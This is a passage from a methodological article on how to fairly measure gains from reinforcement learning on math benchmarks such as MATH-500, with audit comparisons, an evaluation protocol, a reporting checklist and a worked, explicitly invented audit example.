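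The two audits' scores differ most for a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. On MATH-500, it scored 51.7 percent in the audit by Hochlehnert and colleagues and 66.7 percent in the one by Tu and colleagues. Its RL-tuned version, Oat-Zero, scored 73.5 and 74.2 percent. The gain from RL is therefore 21.8 points in the first audit and 7.5 in the second. For the 7-billion-parameter versions, the gains are 15.1 and 11.5 points.

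Both sets of numbers contain warning signs. The three runs behind the 51.7 percent had a standard deviation of 5.5 points. Random sampling on 500 problems can produce a standard deviation of at most about 2.2 points, so something else probably varied between the runs. In the other audit, both Oat-Zero models' scores correspond to a whole number of solved problems on all six tests. That is expected from a single run but very unlikely from the 32-sample averages the paper describes.

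A standard setup can also work very badly for a base model. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 3.3 percent on MATH-500 in the re-run by Hochlehnert and colleagues, while its instruction-tuned version scored 57.5 percent. Lyu found that nearly all of this base model's responses reached the token limit, which suggests that its score was low partly because it didn't stop generating.

Tu and colleagues add that a model may score higher because it stops declining to answer. On a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 unanswered, while an RL-tuned reasoning model of the same size left only 63. On the questions both attempted, their accuracy was about the same (17.4 and 17.1 percent). RL may not be responsible, though, because a distilled model of that size left only 76 unanswered. Papers should report the share of questions left unanswered alongside each score.

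### Adapting every model to the test first

One response to unfamiliar prompts and formats is to train every model on the test's style before scoring it. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, do this in two stages, for the base and RL-tuned models alike:

1. The model trains with GRPO on one problem with a known answer, which teaches it the expected format.
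2. It then trains on the test questions without their answers. For each question it writes 32 responses, and those that give the most common answer receive the reward.

In the original papers, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B led the base model by an average of 27 points, but this lead almost vanished after the adaptation. A Llama-3.2-3B model with extra mathematics pretraining rose from 0.6 to 40.5 percent on MATH-500, while its RL-tuned version fell from 50.0 to 46.3 percent, which reduced the lead from 49.4 points to 5.8. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains come from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning.

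The difficulty is that the adaptation is itself RL. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem in 40 percent of its responses and three different wrong answers in 20 percent each. The majority vote will usually pick the right answer, and training will push its share towards 100 percent. Ordinary RLVR produces the same sharpening. If a wrong answer is the most common, training reinforces that instead. In a medical diagnosis test that omitted the first stage, one model ended up answering "appendicitis" in 99.93 percent of its responses.

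Two of their checks help, but neither isolates the effect of familiarity. When they adapted models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half, the scores were almost the same, so the models were not just fitting particular questions. But practice on 250 competition problems could improve reasoning as well as format. On MATH-500, the majority-vote stage alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score by more than the one-problem stage alone did. If the base model had lacked only the format, the one-problem stage should have produced most of the gain.

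The method can still detect a difference between models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept its lead after adaptation, even though the 3,072-token limit put it at a disadvantage. When Tu and colleagues allowed longer responses on the same kind of problem, the median length was 4,125 tokens for the 7-billion-parameter version and 5,700 for the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

The comparison is fair only for testing whether an expensive RL recipe gives a model anything that about 42,000 responses of nearly label-free RL would not. Most of these recipes don't seem to add much, at least at pass@1. The comparison cannot show that the original RL taught only format, because the adapted base model has also had RL. Adapting the base model with a reward for format alone would be a cleaner control. The 27-point figure also comes from papers with different settings, so some of it could have disappeared without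 any adaptation.

### A protocol for a new comparison

An evaluator can avoid most of these disputes by making the decisions in a fixed order, before seeing any test scores.

1. State the claim. "RL made the model more useful with this prompt" and "RL taught the model to solve new problems" need different tests. The claim should name the exact starting checkpoint and treat the base score as a property of the model and prompt together. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) describes a base model that continued a question with a wrong option and then explained why that option was wrong. The model was writing plausible text, and a program that read off the option would have counted it as a failed attempt.

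2. Fix the test problems and a separate tuning set. At least one test should be newer than the base model. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could answer 53.6 percent of MATH-500 problems from truncated questions, compared with 2.0 percent on a newly released test. They also trained the model on freshly generated arithmetic problems, where correct rewards helped steadily and random ones did not. The evaluator should use the tuning set to choose the RL checkpoint too.

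3. Choose the prompts. Both models get the same candidates and the same number of trial responses, unless the claim is about ordinary use, for which one ordinary prompt is enough.

4. Choose the sampling settings and token limit. The claim decides whether to match temperatures or tune them for each model. The token limit should suit the model with the longer responses. In the measurements by Tu and colleagues, the median response on MATH problems was 648 tokens for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 5,700 for the distilled model built from it.

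5. Choose the extractor and test it by hand on responses from both models. It also helps to ask for the answer in two formats. *R³L* (2026) reports that GRPO training on other problems lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's GSM8K score from 66.5 to 47.4 percent with answer tags, and from 73.8 to 57.6 with a box. Since the loss appears in both formats, the answer format is unlikely to explain it.

6. Set the number of samples n and the largest k. For pass@1 on a 30-problem test, ten samples per problem is a sensible minimum. For pass@k, n should be at least 2k for both models.

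7. Sample, store and re-score. Both models should run on the same hardware, software and numerical precision, and the evaluator should keep every full response. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) ran its control setup twice without changing anything and used the difference as a reference for the effect of each setting. That is a cheap precaution worth copying.

8. Check for lucky guesses. This matters most for mathematics at large k, where the evaluator should read the reasoning behind problems that either model solved only once or twice.

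9. Report intervals for the difference between the models, using a paired bootstrap where no simple formula exists. If the claim is about a training method, it also needs at least a second training run.

The following checklist gives the minimum to publish at each step.

| Step | Report at least | Sign that it went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Starting checkpoint, measure and k | The conclusion mentions new abilities, but the only measure is pass@1 |
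| Problems | Test versions, tuning set, rule for choosing the checkpoint | The gain appears only on tests older than the base model |
| Prompts | Full text for each model and the number tried | The base score is far below other published scores |
| Sampling | Temperature, top-p, token limit and share of responses that reached it | The best temperature is at the end of the range, or one model hits the limit much more often |
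| Extractor | Code and extraction rate for each model | A second extractor changes the gain by several points |
| Samples | n and k for each model | The models have different n, or n equals the largest k |
| Storage | All responses, software versions and precision | Two identical runs differ by as much as the claimed gain |
| Guesses | Number of responses read and share with sound reasoning | The lead depends on problems solved once, by unsound reasoning |
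| Intervals | Paired interval and number of training runs | The interval treats every sample as a separate problem |

Chandak and colleagues ask authors to release their trained weights and individual responses. An outsider needs the weights to test a different prompt, a different temperature or a higher token limit.

### Auditing a gain from 45 to 75 percent

Suppose a paper reports that RL raised a 7-billion-parameter base model's score on MATH-500 from 45 to 75 percent, and concludes that the model learned to reason better. For both models, the evaluation used the RL training prompt, a temperature of 1.0, a limit of 3,000 tokens and an extractor that reads only boxed answers. The models' responses and both sets of weights are public.

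An auditor first re-scores the stored responses, then tunes the prompt and temperature for each model on other problems, and finally raises the token limit. Each row of this invented result keeps the changes from the rows above:

| Change | Base | RL-tuned | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 45 | 75 | 30 |
| Extractor that also reads unboxed answers | 50 | 76 | 26 |
| Best prompt for each model | 60 | 76 | 16 |
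| Best temperature for each model | 66 | 77 | 11 |
| Limit of 16,000 tokens | 66 | 78 | 12 |

Of the 30 points, 4 came from the answer format, 10 from the prompt and 5 from the temperature. The short token limit had reduced the RL-tuned model's lead by one point. That leaves 12 points that none of these settings explains.

The split between prompt and temperature depends on which one the auditor changes first. A better prompt may already steer the base model away from the openings that a lower temperature would avoid. To check, the auditor runs both models once more with the original prompt, the new temperatures and the original token limit. If they score 59 and 77 percent, the lead is 18 points. In this order, temperature accounts for 8 points and the prompt for 7. The total is still 15, so the auditor should report the split for both orders or give only the total.

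To find out how much of the remaining 12-point lead depends on rewarding correct answers, the auditor has to repeat the RL run from the same base model, this time rewarding any boxed answer, right or wrong. If this control scores 70 percent under the final settings, 4 of the 12 points did not need a correctness reward and the other 8 did. The auditor should also test both original models on a contest newer than the base model. If the lead disappears there, that would suggest RL helped the model recall MATH-500 problems, although a much harder contest could also shrink the lead.

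Suppose the difference in success rate has a standard deviation of 35 points across the 500 problems. The standard error of the lead is then 1.6 points, and the 95 percent interval runs from about 9 to 15 points. A second training run with the correctness reward would show how much the result depends on the seed.

These checks don't test whether RL let the model solve problems that the base model couldn't. Testing that with pass@256 would take at least 512 responses to each problem, or 256,000 per model for 500 problems, and the auditor would have to check the rarely solved problems for lucky guesses. MATH-500 would be a poor choice because the base model would probably solve nearly all of it with that many attempts.

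The published 30-point gain is still correct for the original prompt and settings. For the claim about reasoning, the paper should instead report that RL raised the score from 66 to 78 percent when each model used the best settings found for it. It should also report that the interval for this 12-point gain is 9 to 15 points, and that a format-only reward produced about a third of the gain.
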